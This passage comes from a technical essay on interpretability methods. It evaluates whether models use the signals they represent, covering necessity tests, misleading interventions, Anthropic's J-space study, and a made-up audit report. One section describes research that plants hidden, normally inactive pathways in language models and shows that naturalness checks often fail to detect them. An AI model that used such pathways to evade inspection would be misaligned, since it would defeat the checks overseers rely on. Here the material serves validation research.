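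The protocol therefore has a second stage, which tests individual objects. This stage had 36 candidates, 12 in each of three classes. A class qualified only if at least eight of its candidates showed a clear enough contrast in control models. Cross-step bridges qualified with eight, but interaction objects and query–source relations had only four each. All 12 cross-step bridges then failed the necessity test, which left the whole family "Unsupported".

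When the researchers resampled the 96 sets 1,000 times, the verdict was "Unsupported" in 998 cases and "Undetermined" in two. So the verdict hardly depends on which sentences they used, but the resampling doesn't show that the search could have found a causal object. The search could find cross-step bridges, since it found the right object in all three models in which the researchers had planted one. They ran no such test for the other two classes, which had already been eliminated before the necessity test. The software that matched output steps to parts of the sentence also located the verb every time but never the names, which may have made query–source relations especially hard to detect. The negative result is therefore convincing for cross-step bridges and weak for the other 24 objects.

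The geometry explanation that failed was narrower than its name suggests, so its failure is not evidence against representational geometry in general. The evidence that the binding signal was present also relied on distance, since it came from assigning each internal state to the role with the nearest average.

The evidence for such a demanding procedure comes from 41 examples with a known answer, in 34 of which the model did not use the signal. Treating every recoverable signal as used gave 13 false "Causal-use" verdicts, and relying on interventions without the gates gave seven. The full protocol gave one and still recognised all seven causal cases, although it withheld judgement on six of the 41 examples. It was weakest at recognising "Present-only" cases, identifying only one of three held-out geometry controls. All these tests used T5 models and artificial sentences.

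### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Interventions can also mislead, because they can push activations into states that the model never reaches by itself. In the toy network, feature 1 played no part in the final decision. Suppose the network also had a rule that made it answer "vehicle" whenever feature 1 exceeded 6. No picture would trigger this rule, because feature 1 never exceeds 4. An investigator who raised the cat's feature 1 from 3 to 8 would see the answer change to "vehicle", and might wrongly conclude that the network normally uses feature 1 to recognise vehicles.

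*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common kinds of intervention produce unnatural states. These states are harmless for some claims, but they can activate hidden pathways. Adding a penalty on them reduced the problem, but the study did not find a general way to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested possible ways to do so by planting hidden pathways in four language models, which had to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour didn't change. By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

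Checking whether the altered activation looked natural did not distinguish genuine successes from interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The planted-pathway successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were, possibly because the pathways allowed small changes to alter the answer. A test of naturalness alone could therefore miss interventions that succeed through a planted pathway.

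Liu and Chen's alternative reruns the intervention while keeping each unit later in the network within the range seen in normal runs with the same answer. It then measures how much the model's preference for that answer drops, divided by a typical natural preference. If the preference drops from 5 to 0.5 and a typical natural preference is 4, the result is 4.5/4, or about 1.1. The test had AUCs of 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway drove individual units outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

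The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the most effective intervention. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns which direction to swap between two inputs to produce the expected answer. In pronoun-task tests where the planted pathways visibly affected individual units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5% in GPT-2, the only model the researchers tried it on.

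However, real models may rarely contain such pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions, where 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious.

The reply is partly right. The test caught 80% to 94% of the successes that came through the wrong mechanism when the planted pathway drove individual units out of range, so such pathways are probably rare under standard interventions. But it caught at most 2.6% when each unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural. At that rate, the test would have flagged very few successes in the unmodified models even if all of them had relied on unnatural combinations.

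### A small part of the representation with a large effect

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces a study of the company's own Claude models that combines a structural claim with interventions. The study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, finds a direction in the model's activations for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. Moving an activation along this direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce that word now or later. The researchers define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions can explain.

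For a typical concept, the J-space component accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variance. To find out how much it matters, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped part of the representation of its choice for the same part of another item's. They swapped either the J-space component or the rest, and scaled both changes to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space component and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

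This is strong evidence against judging a signal's importance by its variance, but the experiment scaled both parts to the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the scaling enlarged it roughly fourfold relative to the rest. The experiment therefore shows which directions have more effect for a change of a given size, not how much each part contributes at its natural size. An effect on the model's answers is also expected, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on its words.

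A test of unspoken reasoning is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 similar prompts, swapping the J-space component of the unspoken concept produced the intended answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest of the concept's representation did so in 28%. When the researchers swapped the rest but held the relevant J-space values at their original level, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%, which suggests that the rest works mainly through the J-space. However, holding some values fixed while changing others can create the kind of unnatural combination that Liu and Chen's test does not reliably detect.

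The study also found a signal that was present in several tasks but used in only some of them. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The direction for the language's name had appeared at similar rates in both tasks. This experiment used only eight passages.

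Anthropic also published invited views from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. These are useful, but they don't replace independent replication. Others can at least try the method on open models, for which readouts are publicly available.

### A specimen audit report

The following report concerns an invented language model that labels patients' messages as urgent or routine. All the numbers are made up.

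| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model uses the "urgency direction" in layer 20 to label English messages of up to 200 words. This direction is the average activation for 1,000 urgent messages minus the average for 1,000 routine ones. |
| Measure | In a new sample, position along the direction separates urgent from routine messages with an AUC of 0.93. |
| Null | The auditor shuffles the labels only among messages with similar lengths and equal numbers of alarming words, such as "blood". The AUC exceeds 0.74 in 5% of shuffles. |
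| Forecast | On 500 further messages, closeness to the midpoint of the direction predicts the model's mistakes with an AUC of 0.74. The model's own confidence predicts them with an AUC of 0.81, and adding the direction brings no improvement. |
| Intervention | The auditor takes 200 pairs of messages that differ in one symptom, and gives each urgent message its partner's position along the direction. The label changes in 62 pairs. |
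| Matched control | A change of the same size along a direction for the patient's age alters the label in 56 pairs. The advantage is 3 percentage points (95% interval −6 to 12). The auditor had set a minimum of 20 in advance. |
| Positive control | Swapping the whole layer-20 activation changes the label in 176 pairs. |
| Range check | Keeping later units within their normal range reverses 5 of the 62 changes. |
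| Other choices | Across three layers, four prompt wordings and two samples for finding the direction (24 combinations), the advantage ranges from −4 to 7 points. |
| Verdict | Present-only. The model represents urgency in a way that length and alarming words don't explain, but the tests don't support the claim that it uses this direction to label messages. |

The positive control shows that the label was not yet fixed at layer 20, so that cannot be why the intervention failed. Something in that layer can still change the label, perhaps another direction or several directions together. The auditor could look for it by swapping progressively smaller parts of the activation. If an algorithm does the search, the range check matters more, because such a search is especially likely to find a pathway that the model never uses.
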